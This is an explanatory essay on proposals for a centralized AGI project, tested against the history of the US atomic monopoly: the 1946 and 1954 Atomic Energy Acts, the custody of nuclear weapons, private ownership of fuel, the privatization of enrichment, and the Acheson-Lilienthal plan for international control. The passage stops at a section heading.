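# Whether centralized technology monopolies have ever relinquished control

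## What would it mean for a technology monopoly to give up control?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build it. Some policy proposals would replace that competition with a centralized AGI project, meaning a single national, international or corporate project with exclusive control over developing the most advanced AI. Advocates usually justify this on grounds of safety and national security. Some also promise that the project would keep its monopoly through the most dangerous period and then give up control. Governments, consortia and firms have held exclusive control over powerful technologies before, so this promise can be checked against their record.

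### The argument over centralizing AGI

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that lawmakers "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a high-priority defence rating for the supplies they need. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. The recommendation does not require the companies to merge or stop competing, so on its face it falls short of a monopoly. It also sets no end date for the programme and no condition for ending it.

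Researchers who worry about AI risk are divided over whether to centralize AI development. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, compares one Western project with several. A single project would remove the pressure on Western developers to cut corners to beat one another, though regulation might achieve much of that too, and rivals have reasons to expose each other's failings. The effect on the race with China was unclear, because pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead, leaving time to slow down later, but Beijing might respond by centralizing too and trying harder to steal the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run it). The effect on the concentration of power looked clearer, because a single project would face no Western peer with the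 expertise and motive to expose malpractice, would work more closely with the US government, and would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. Forethought's best guess was that centralization is "probably net bad", though it stressed how uncertain this was.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) takes a more favourable view of a different design, a project run by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. It tentatively ranks this design above a purely American project, regulated private companies and a project under the United Nations. It proposes "at least a short-term monopoly" so that the developer can slow down at critical points, hold back dangerous uses and secure the weights more easily. Both notes treat concentrated power as a leading danger. They seem to differ mainly on how far checks written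 into a project's design can be relied on once the project has become powerful.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, object for different reasons. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe by default. They think an American national project would feed an arms race and could produce systems that nobody can control, and they would prefer to build the means for a worldwide halt. They also consider how a national project would end, and note that changing course requires the right incentives because "those in power may have to give it up". Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no side on centralization and advises a government project to plan its end-state from the beginning. Her discussion of that end-state is mostly about hostile countries and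 how to use a decisive lead without violence, with much less about who should control the project afterwards.

By 2026 the argument had become a political dispute over nationalization. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column for the news outlet Zeteo, argued that a few rich owners cannot keep control of a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction. When some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national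 defence.

Adam Thierer had already made the opposite case in June, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of each large AI company, and to reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking stakes. Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalization through equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships. He argues that under either, officials would choose which firms and technical approaches survive, and that taxes and general regulation could deal with the risks with less harm to innovation.

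### Five ways to let go

A state can control a technology without owning the company that makes it, or own part of the company without controlling the technology, and much of this dispute conflates the two. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that "nationalization" can cover custody of an AI system, authority to release it, rules on who gets access, and the final say over all of these. In 2026, access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 was restricted for a time at the US government's direction, while the company remained privately owned. OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 per cent stake, worth about $42.6 billion according to the reporting quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). A stake of that size would give the government a claim on profits, but would not by itself let it decide what OpenAI builds.

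The phrase "giving up control" is just as imprecise. A technology monopoly exists when one body, whether a state, an agency, a consortium or a firm, has exclusive control over developing or operating a technology. This control may be established by law or exist only in practice. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the US government might gain a monopoly on AGI in practice, without buying any companies, by using the Defense Production Act to claim the computing power that everyone else would need. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this.

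Suppose a county runs the only ferry across a river, bans all other boats, and carries only its own employees. It could give up control in five ways.

- Change of holder: the monopoly passes to another body and stays a monopoly. The county hands the ferry, and the ban on other boats, to the state government.
- Shared control: others gain votes or vetoes over the monopoly's decisions. The town on the far bank gets seats on the board that sets the timetable.
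- Open access: others may use the technology, but the holder still owns and runs it. The public may now ride the county's boat.
- Open entry: others may build or own the technology themselves. The county lifts the ban, and anyone with a boat may carry passengers.
- Sale or dissolution: the holder sells the assets or ceases to exist. The county auctions the ferry, or shuts the service down.

A commuter would say the county gave up its monopoly when it let the public aboard, while a boatman who wants to run his own service would say it didn't, and both would be right. The kinds of giving up control also overlap. If the county sells the ferry to a private company and the ban on rival services passes to the buyer, the sale is also a change of holder, and passengers may find the new owner harder to deal with than the county. Even if anyone may run a ferry, little may change if nobody else can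 afford a boat.

The same distinctions would apply to an AGI project. A project that sold its models' services to every company on earth would have opened access, but it would still decide what the models may do, whom to cut off and what to build next. If it published the weights of an older model, it would give up more control, since others could then run copies beyond its reach. But as long as the law forbade anyone else to train a newer model, the project would keep its monopoly on development. A project that gave allied governments votes would share control with those governments and no one else. An advocate who promised to "release control" could honestly mean any one of these, while the audience understood another.

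### What the written terms can say

A promise to let go may come with written terms, and the terms work differently from one another.

An exit condition is a stated event or finding after which the holder must give up some or all of its control. The county might agree that its ferry monopoly ends when a bridge opens. Somebody has to decide whether the condition has been met, which is easy with a bridge but could be very hard with a judgment such as "the dangerous period is over".

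A sunset clause makes an authority or institution lapse on a set date unless someone renews it. If the ban on other boats expires in ten years, its defenders have to go back to the county council and win a vote to keep the ban. The clause is attractive because the monopoly ends if nobody acts, but its weakness is that the council may renew out of habit.

A renegotiation clause requires the parties to an agreement to replace temporary terms with new ones by a set date. The draft treaty in Forethought's 2026 note includes one, with a deadline of five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes sooner. Such a clause obliges the parties to negotiate, but it does not require the stronger party to accept less than it already has.

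Much then depends on the default, which is what happens if the parties cannot agree when an end date or exit condition arrives. If the provisional ferry terms continue, the town that likes them has a strong incentive to stall. If the ferry stops instead, the town that needs it most will concede the most. If the agreement doesn't specify a default, whoever controls the ferry has the advantage in practice.

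### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when others do not believe a promise because the party making it will later be able to break it and gain by doing so. Suppose a county asks the private boatmen on a river to stop work for ten years while it builds a proper landing, and promises to let them back afterwards. The boatmen may think the county is sincere. But they can foresee that in ten years they will have sold their boats and found other work, the county will rely on the fares, and nobody on the river will be able to make it keep its word. So they refuse, even if the landing would have left everyone better off. Better intentions today do not help, because the problem is who will hold the power later. An arrangement under which the county would still lose by breaking its promise might help, such as a large bond held by a third party, or a few private boats kept in working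 order.

In 2017, OpenAI's founders argued over who would control AGI while they were negotiating over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, which later fought him in court, Elon Musk wanted majority equity and initial control of the board, and wanted to be chief executive. Musk said he did not want to control the final AGI. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a September 20 email in which his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told him they feared he would keep absolute control anyway, "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. In Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they reply that the company would matter far more than any individual once it was on track to AGI, which means that threatening to leave would lose its force just when they needed it.

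Altman was open to letting Musk have control up to a certain milestone, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running log of news from the court case. The milestone would have been a small-scale exit condition, a point set in advance at which control ends. Even with that assurance, and even though they had founded OpenAI together, the two sides never agreed on terms. OpenAI says this was because no individual should have absolute control.

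Forethought's 2024 note applies similar reasoning to a government-backed project. Designers could give a single project checks and balances, or let many companies compete to sell its services. But these safeguards would be policy choices, so they would be "easier to go back on" than the competitive pressure that makes a firm serve its customers to survive. The 2026 proposal tries to address this weakness with hardware and encryption that would stop the United States from taking over once AGI exists.

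### What to ask of each case

Four cases bear most directly on the AGI promise: the American atomic programme; the Baruch Plan, a failed American offer to put atomic energy under international control; the satellite organization Intelsat, Forethought's preferred model; and the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American military's satellite navigation system. Whether these and other monopolies gave up control needs a longer answer than yes or no.

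We need to ask what the holder gave up, in terms of the five kinds of release, and what it kept, because a holder can open the visible part of a system and keep the part everything else depends on. We also need to ask who pushed for the change. It might have been the holder itself, its customers, its partners, or a rival that had built the same thing.

How long did the monopoly take to give up control, counting from when it began and, if anyone promised to give it up, from that promise? Speed may matter more for AGI than it did for earlier technologies. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. If months matter that much, a monopoly that took decades to loosen offers little reassurance.

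Finally, we need to ask whether the holder gave up control because of a written term or outside pressure. Both can be present at once, and timing is often the best way to distinguish their effects. If a holder gives up control on the date set in a treaty, with no current or likely rival, that is evidence that written terms can bind. If it does so early or years late because a competitor has appeared, the competition is mostly responsible.

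## Did civilian control of the atomic programme end the government's monopoly?

The United States Army ran the Manhattan Project, which the U.S.-China Commission took as its model for an AGI programme. The project produced the first atomic bombs in secret, and when Japan surrendered in August 1945 nobody had settled who would run the programme in peacetime. Congress eventually passed a law giving it to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over on 1 January 1947. This moved the monopoly from one part of the government to another, though supporters of civilian control counted it as a victory. The same law tightened the monopoly against private companies, inventors and allied governments. The government began to let others in from 1954, but it still has a legal monopoly on weapons.

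The United States government had two atomic monopolies in these years. By law, it had exclusive control over atomic energy at home, and it was also the only government in the world with the bomb. American law could not preserve the second monopoly because it depended on know-how. That monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. The United States did not choose to give it up, but losing it changed what the government was willing to do with its legal control at home.

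### Two bills, and a commission in both

Before the Second World War ended, a committee advising President Harry Truman on the bomb began drafting a postwar law on atomic energy, with help from Kenneth Royall of the War Department and the attorney William Marbury, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. On 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass the resulting May-Johnson bill, named after its sponsors, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. May at first allowed only one day of public hearings. According to *The May-Johnson Bill*, a page from an online history of the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant testified that the bill's sweeping powers were necessary and that only government control could prevent misuse.

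Neither the May-Johnson bill nor the bill that eventually replaced it proposed to end the government's monopoly. The dispute was about who would hold the monopoly and who could check the holder. Histories often overstate the choice by describing it as one between military and civilian control. The May-Johnson bill would also have created a commission, with sole custody of raw materials, plants, technical information and patents, and its replacement concentrated ownership in much the same way. Members of the May-Johnson commission would have served part-time and left the daily work to a full-time administrator and deputy. Opponents objected that serving officers could fill these posts.

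The scientists who had built the bomb seem to have objected to secrecy and unaccountable power at least as much as to military control. Researchers in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, complained in a petition that neither the commission nor its administrator would answer to the President or anyone else, and that their own security rules would leave them "virtually immune from outside criticism or review". The physicist Leo Szilard and a colleague testified that the bill would keep young scientists out of the field. Anyone who broke the security rules would have faced a fine of up to $100,000 and a prison term, which *The May-Johnson Bill* gives as ten years and the museum gives as five.

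Szilard, Edward Condon, Harold Urey and others went to Washington to lobby. They had little political experience, and the federation they founded had a small office and one secretary. But the public listened to the men who had made the bomb, and groups including the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, took their side. May conceded a second day of hearings. Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan delayed the bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre, and Truman withdrew his support.

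Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who chaired a new special committee on atomic energy, introduced a replacement bill on 20 December. His commission would have five full-time civilian members, and it would hold the finished bombs as well as make them. According to *The McMahon Bill*, from the same online history, Groves objected to both points and to what he considered weak security. He thought part-time posts would attract more eminent people.

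To meet the military's objections, the Senate accepted an amendment from Vandenberg that created a Military Liaison Committee of representatives from the War and Navy Departments. The AEC had to consult this committee on everything the committee thought had a military application. If the committee disliked a decision, it could complain to the Secretary of War or of the Navy, who could take the matter to the President for a final ruling. A military officer would also head the AEC's weapons division. The Senate approved the bill on 1 June 1946, the House approved it on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

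The Army lost the atomic programme within seventeen months of Hiroshima, against the wishes of the general who ran it. This happened because Congress and the President had authority over the Army, and a well-organized group with unusual prestige persuaded them to reassign its work. No exit condition or end date forced the transfer. Once the federal government as a whole held the monopoly, there was no higher authority to which a similar campaign could appeal.

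### A stricter monopoly

The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) lists "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among its aims, but its operative clauses left private companies very little room to compete. Only the AEC could own plants for producing fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium, used in bombs and reactors), except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The AEC also became the owner of all fissionable material in the country, including any that private researchers might lawfully produce later, and had to compensate the former owners. It could distribute material for research and medicine, but it kept the title and could never distribute enough for a weapon. Even transferring uranium ore required a licence once the ore had been mined.

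A less conspicuous clause probably did the most to keep business out. The AEC could license companies to use atomic energy, but not for activities that produced fissionable material in the process, with narrow exceptions for research and for work in the AEC's own plants. Because a power reactor that burns uranium inevitably makes some plutonium, a private company could not in practice own one.

Congress also banned patents on any invention useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones, with compensation. Anyone who made such an invention had to report it to the AEC, normally within sixty days. These rules removed one way for private parties to establish themselves in the field while waiting for the law to change.

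The Act's control of information went further still. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the AEC decided that publication was safe. The category applied no matter who had written the data down, even if no government employee had ever seen them. Disclosing restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be punished by execution, and disclosing them with reason to believe that this would help a foreign nation carried up to ten years in prison. The National WWII Museum credits the scientists with having relaxed the restrictions on sharing knowledge, and the Act does promise free exchange of basic science. But its penalties for deliberate betrayal were far harsher than the ten years the scientists had campaigned against. *US Atomic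 Energy Act of 1946*, an entry in The President and the Bomb's document collection on nuclear launch authority, attributes the heavy punishments to last-minute changes that thwarted some of the scientists' goals.

The Act shut out allies too. Britain and Canada had been partners in the Manhattan Project, contributing scientists and, in Canada's case, uranium, but Congress made no exception for them. The AEC could not give fissionable material to any foreign government or exchange information with other nations, even on industrial uses. Most members of Congress did not know the terms of the wartime agreements, which were secret. Britain responded by building its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. The United States resumed full cooperation on weapons design in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb and shown that it could develop nuclear weapons without American help.

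Congress did include some ways to lift the Act's restrictions. The ban on exchanging industrial information would last until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective and enforceable international safeguards against destructive uses existed. This was a proper condition for ending the ban, but Congress, which would judge whether it had been met, was part of the government that held the monopoly. Congress never made the declaration, and replaced the rule in 1954 instead. A later treaty would also have overridden any conflicting part of the Act. This left room for the Baruch Plan, the American offer of international control then before the United Nations, but the plan was never adopted.

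Some defenders of the Act did not expect the American lead to last. Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored the bill in the House, argued that any advantage in weapons could only be temporary, but that freer research could keep the country ahead in science, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The advantage in weapons did prove temporary, lasting another three years.

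Civilians now ran the programme, but weapons production determined its scale. In early 1947 AEC staff and the service secretaries drafted a directive in which the military urged putting weapons production first, and the commissioners approved it. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once-secret study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), describes the 3 April meeting at which David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, told Truman how many bombs there were. The number was so secret that the written report left a blank for it. There were about thirteen, none of them assembled, and Truman was shocked. Large increases in the stockpile became possible about a year and a half later, and the Soviet test and the Korean War added to the pressure for more.

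The pattern still held in the 1960s. In its annual report for 1964, the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) reported net operating costs of $2.7 billion for the fiscal year. Spending on making, developing and testing weapons had risen by $108 million, while spending on all its other research and development had risen by $82 million. The AEC had fourteen reactors making plutonium, and its three enrichment plants drew 5,250 megawatts of electricity, about ten times the planned output of a large commercial nuclear plant of the day. Some of the enriched uranium went to civilian reactors, but few existed yet. The AEC also announced 29 underground weapons tests that year.

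### The bombs go back to the military

Civilian custody of the bombs, meaning physical possession, was the part of the 1946 settlement that Groves had most reason to dislike, and it was the first to erode. *The President and the Bomb* points out that the 1946 Act does not address the separate question of who decides to use the weapons. In practice the President reserved that decision for himself, whoever had custody.

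The Army handed the stockpile to the AEC in the last weeks of 1946, and the armed services began asking for it back almost at once. General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, wrote to Lilienthal in November 1947 that the forces needed custody of the bombs to be ready to use them at any time. General Kenneth Nichols, who led the services' atomic weapons organization, argued in a later memorandum that the chain of command should run unbroken from the President to the unit that fights, and that soldiers cannot rely on a weapon they have never handled or repaired. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain and that his scientists needed to inspect the stockpile regularly to improve the designs.

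Secretary of Defense James Forrestal took the dispute to Truman on 21 July 1948, a month after the Soviet Union had blockaded Berlin. Truman refused. In a public statement three days later, he called custody of atomic weapons "the proper function of the civil authorities". His formal reply to Forrestal also mentioned the close link between custody and research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the world situation. He had told Forrestal privately that he might reconsider the question, perhaps after the autumn elections.

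Civilians still had formal custody of the bombs, but the services trained their own technicians in case the President agreed to transfer it. By 1950 these technicians were doing most of the inspection and maintenance under AEC supervision. At one permanent storage site, code-named Baker, the AEC had eleven people and the military about 500. Bradbury's argument that soldiers could not look after the bombs had become hard to defend.

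After the Korean War broke out in June 1950, Truman let the military take non-nuclear bomb components to Britain, Guam and an aircraft carrier. The nuclear cores stayed in the United States with the AEC, ready to be flown out quickly in an emergency. In April 1951 Truman released a small number of nuclear components, which the Air Force moved to Guam in June. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, learned of the request only by chance, and Truman had already decided by the time they met. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), at least one commissioner now thought AEC custody was "an empty concept".

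In September 1952 Truman approved a general rule that the Defense Department would hold all weapons overseas and as many at home as readiness required, while the AEC would keep the rest. In June 1953 his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, allowed the military to deploy a nuclear core for every set of non-nuclear parts already stationed at bases and on ships under sole American control. By 1959 the Defense Department had full custody of every weapon at the services' own storage sites, and it took over the remaining stockpile in 1966 and 1967.

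It took the military about four years to recover the first nuclear components and twenty to recover the whole stockpile. A crisis alone was not enough, since Truman refused to transfer the weapons during the Berlin blockade. He seems to have changed course by 1951 because the Soviet Union had the bomb, American forces were fighting in Asia, and the services could do the technical work themselves. The 1946 Act had always allowed the President to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he judged it necessary for national defence, without asking Congress or the AEC. Civilian custody therefore depended on each president continuing to want it.

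### Private reactors, government fuel

By the early 1950s the argument for keeping reactor technology entirely in government hands had weakened. In December 1953 Eisenhower told the United Nations that any American atomic monopoly had ended several years earlier, and proposed international cooperation on peaceful uses of atomic energy. His administration and the leaders of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted American companies to invest in nuclear power and to sell reactors abroad before the British and the Soviets did. Manufacturers and some electricity companies wanted to enter the business but also wanted the government to keep paying for much of the research.

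The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which Eisenhower signed on 30 August, allowed private companies to own and operate reactors under an AEC licence. This was the first real instance of open entry. Companies could also own plants that produced fissionable material, which the Act renamed "special nuclear material". The Act also let the AEC supply material to friendly countries under formal agreements for cooperation, ending the flat ban of 1946.

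All special nuclear material in the country, whoever made it, still belonged to the United States, which Congress declared "essential to the common defense and security". A company could own a reactor, but the fuel was borrowed, so the company needed the AEC's continuing consent to run it. The AEC could charge for the use of the fuel and set the conditions, and every licence had to confirm that title stayed with the government. Any plutonium the reactor made was also government property, and the AEC paid the company a price that the AEC considered fair. The government could take the fuel back in a war or national emergency.

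Under the 1954 Act, the AEC could issue ordinary commercial licences for a type of reactor only after finding in writing that the type was "of practical value" for industry. Until then, it could license power reactors only as research and development. Ten years later it had made no such finding. Yet in early 1964 the Jersey Central Power & Light Company announced that it had chosen a nuclear plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, in competition with coal and oil, and would build it without AEC money.

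The coal industry most wanted the AEC to declare the condition met. In May 1964 the National Coal Policy Conference, the National Coal Association and the United Mine Workers petitioned it to find that the main types of reactor had practical value. By the AEC's own account, such a finding would in essence have ended direct federal aid for new reactors of those types, which explains why the coal industry wanted it. The AEC sought public comments, received more than a hundred, and scheduled a hearing for January 1965. It still did not make the finding, and Congress dropped the requirement in 1970. Although the question seemed technical, the answer determined who would receive subsidies, and the AEC had to decide it while also sponsoring the nuclear industry.

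### The government sells its fuel

In March 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) itself asked Congress to end compulsory government ownership of nuclear fuel. The companies, the AEC and the Joint Committee had discussed the change informally for several years, and industry representatives testified in favour. President Lyndon Johnson signed the resulting law on 26 August 1964. In his *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), he called the old requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". The AEC presented the year as a step towards making the programme "less a Government monopoly and more a cooperative partnership".

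The law set out a nine-year transition.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 26 August 1964 | Private parties may own nuclear fuel |
| 1 January 1969 | The AEC may enrich privately owned uranium for a fee |
| 31 December 1970 | The AEC stops leasing new fuel to power companies, and its guarantee to buy the plutonium they produce expires |
| 30 June 1973 | Power companies must have bought or returned all the fuel they lease |

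These dates were fixed in the statute and needed no further finding or vote to take effect. But the AEC, which held the monopoly, had proposed the change and had good reason to want it. Without the law, it expected to have three or four billion dollars tied up in reactor fuel by 1980. Selling the fuel moved that cost to the power companies, which the AEC expected to raise the price of nuclear electricity slightly, by about 0.2 to 0.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour. It expected competition and the new enrichment service to cancel out the rise in the 1970s. American uranium mines would gain private customers just as the AEC's commitments to buy from them ran out at the end of 1970. Foreign buyers who could count on American enrichment would be more likely to choose American reactors.

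In 1954 the U.S. Congress called public ownership of nuclear fuel essential to national security, but ten years later it allowed private ownership. The government could give up ownership because it had other means of control. The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) states in its closing sections that nothing in it reduces the government's power to regulate nuclear material and plants, or to attach safeguards to exports. Anyone who owned fuel still needed a licence to hold it.

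The AEC also kept control of enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, from less than one per cent in natural uranium to the few per cent that most American reactors need. A power company could own its uranium from 1964, but the uranium had to go through an AEC plant before the company could use it. Because the government still controlled the plants, companies had open access to enrichment but not open entry. The AEC could even refuse to enrich foreign uranium for American reactors, as far as necessary to keep domestic mines in business.

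The AEC gave up control quite readily where others could do the work and no weapon was at stake. Among its smaller withdrawals that year, it stopped making six radioactive isotopes, used in medicine and industry, once private firms could supply them. By the end of 1964 it was offering licences on 8,409 American patents.

### The AEC is abolished, and enrichment goes private

The AEC always struggled to balance designing and producing weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power and deciding whether each civilian plant was safe enough to operate. Until 1975, it was the federal agency mainly responsible for protecting the public from the hazards of civilian nuclear energy (Walker, 1997). Critics of nuclear power argued that an agency could not regulate an industry it was trying to build, and by the early 1970s many members of Congress agreed. After the oil embargo of 1973, the Nixon and Ford administrations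 also wanted one agency to coordinate the government's scattered research on all sources of energy.

Splitting the AEC answered both demands. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories, the enrichment plants and the weapons work, and in October 1977 it became part of the new Department of Energy. That department's duties included "the design, construction, and testing of nuclear weapons" (Fehner and Holl, *Department of Energy 1977-1994*).

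The body that had held the atomic monopoly for 28 years thus ceased to exist, but the government kept its monopoly on weapons. For anyone who wanted to build a bomb or an enrichment plant, the change was mostly in the name of the agency in charge. The public did gain a regulator with no stake in the industry's growth, but this improved oversight of private reactors, which the government had already stopped monopolizing.

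Enrichment stayed with the government for another two decades. In 1975 Ford asked Congress for a programme to bring in private companies, but Congress did not pass the bill. Competition from abroad eventually weakened the government's control. The United States had once enriched nearly all the uranium for reactors outside the communist world, but from the 1970s European producers took many of its customers. One of these producers was Urenco, whose centrifuges needed a small fraction of the electricity that the old American plants did. In 1992 Congress moved the business into a government-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), hoping it could compete if run commercially. The government sold the company to private investors in July 1998, raising about $1.9 billion for the Treasury.

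The economist Joseph Stiglitz, then chairman of President Bill Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, criticised the sale. USEC was the government's agent for buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, under a programme meant to keep it out of dangerous hands. Stiglitz argued that a private company would have a reason to keep cheap Russian uranium off the market, because it competed with the company's own product. Since his objection was to the company's incentives, assurances about the new managers' good intentions could not answer it.

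The government sold an entire business, which on paper made this the most complete release of control in the history of the atomic programme. But it kept ownership of the two enrichment plants and leased them to the company, and no other company enriched uranium commercially in the United States until Urenco opened a plant in New Mexico in 2010. For twelve years, then, the sale mainly replaced a public monopoly with a private one. The private monopoly was also weak, because foreign suppliers could undercut it. USEC closed one of the ageing plants in 2001, stopped enriching at the other in 2013, struggled to finance its own centrifuge plant, and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. It emerged that September as Centrus Energy.

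The government gave up enrichment about half a century after the AEC took over the plants, and only after losing its hold on the world market. The business it sold had already lost much of its power to exclude others, and the buyers' company went bankrupt within sixteen years.

### What the government never released

Through all these changes, Congress never opened the making of nuclear weapons to anyone outside the government's control. Private contractors have run government laboratories and plants since the Manhattan Project, but on the government's orders, and they own neither the bombs nor the designs. The 1954 Act made it unlawful for any person to make, own or transfer an atomic weapon without government authority, and it is still in force. *Atomic Energy Act of 1954, United States of America*, an entry in the World Intellectual Property Organization's legal database, lists amendments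 up to July 2024. Other countries got the bomb by developing or stealing the knowledge, or with help from one another. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then committed the United States not to help any more countries get it.

Secrecy about design has proved nearly as durable. The 1954 Act kept the category of restricted data and gave officials a procedure for removing information from it, which they have used widely for reactors and sparingly for weapons. A fact about bomb design is therefore secret, however old it is, until someone in the government decides otherwise. Wellerstein (2018), in *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons*, notes for example that censors removed many of the numbers, and the names of many countries where the weapons were kept, from the Pentagon's history of custody, although outside researchers later worked out much of what was missing.

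The government can also take back documents it has released. Under an amendment that Congress passed in 1998, security staff from the Air Force and the Department of Energy have searched the National Archives for papers bearing on nuclear weapons. Brill's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the introduction to a collection of declassified documents, reports that nearly twenty years later they were still going through the boxes one at a time and withdrawing papers that had been open to the public.

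## Why did the offer to place atomic energy under international control fail?

In June 1946, the United States offered to hand the dangerous parts of atomic technology to an international authority. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after international control was working. The Soviet Union replied that the bombs should be destroyed first. The two sides never agreed on the order, and the American monopoly on the bomb ended in 1949 when the Soviet Union tested its own.

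In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the episode for lessons about AI and other new technologies. They regard it as a rare case in which influential people in the leading country "seriously considered giving up their monopoly".

### Why inspection would not be enough

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no nation could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons. Two months later the United Nations General Assembly created a commission to work out how to control them. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Three of its five members, Groves, Bush and Conant, had testified for the May-Johnson bill. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, later the AEC's first chairman. They included the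 physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. After seven weeks, the consultants set out their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The consultants unanimously rejected a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and rely on inspectors to catch cheats, although they had started from that idea and most people who had thought about the problem favored it. Their main technical reason was that producing atomic power and making a bomb share much of the same process. If nations could run their own uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors on a promise to use them peacefully, an inspector would have to judge what the operator intended. The inspector would also need to know as much as the operator, because nobody can search intelligently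 for a factory that works on a principle unknown to them.

The consultants thought the human difficulties were even worse. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the meters. Able scientists would not want such dreary work, and every search would imply that the host country was lying. And a government that feared its neighbour was cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

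The consultants wanted to keep inspection but make it easier by forbidding nations to carry on the dangerous activities at all. Any uranium mine an inspector found in national hands would then be a violation, whatever the nation meant to do with the ore.

### What the Authority would own

The plan would have created an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would have owned or leased every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and run the mines and refineries. It would also have owned and run the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Only the Authority would have done research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of any new way to make a bomb.

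Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, including running small research reactors, making medical isotopes and, in time, operating some power reactors on fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to remain the Authority's monopoly. They hoped to make the leased fuel safe by "denaturing" it, or mixing in substances that would make it unusable in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is not technically possible, so the line between safe and dangerous activities was less reliable than the consultants believed.

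The plan mostly transferred the American monopoly to an international Authority, which the members of the United Nations would control jointly. Only the safer activities would be open to all. The consultants warned against giving the Authority more power than security required, but they proposed no date or condition for ending its monopoly.

The consultants thought carefully about what would happen if the arrangement collapsed. The Authority could not defend a plant against the country around it, and a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. So they proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others could seize those on their own, and nations would not have to rely entirely on the goodwill of whoever was strongest.

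This protection would exist only once the plants had been spread among countries. At the start they were all in the United States, and the consultants admitted that other countries would then have no security except America's peaceful intentions or secret programmes of their own. The consultants left most of the order of the transition to negotiation, because they thought it would affect whether nations accepted the plan but not whether it worked. They insisted only that control of raw materials come first. Acheson's committee added that the plan did not commit the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or at any particular time.

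### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

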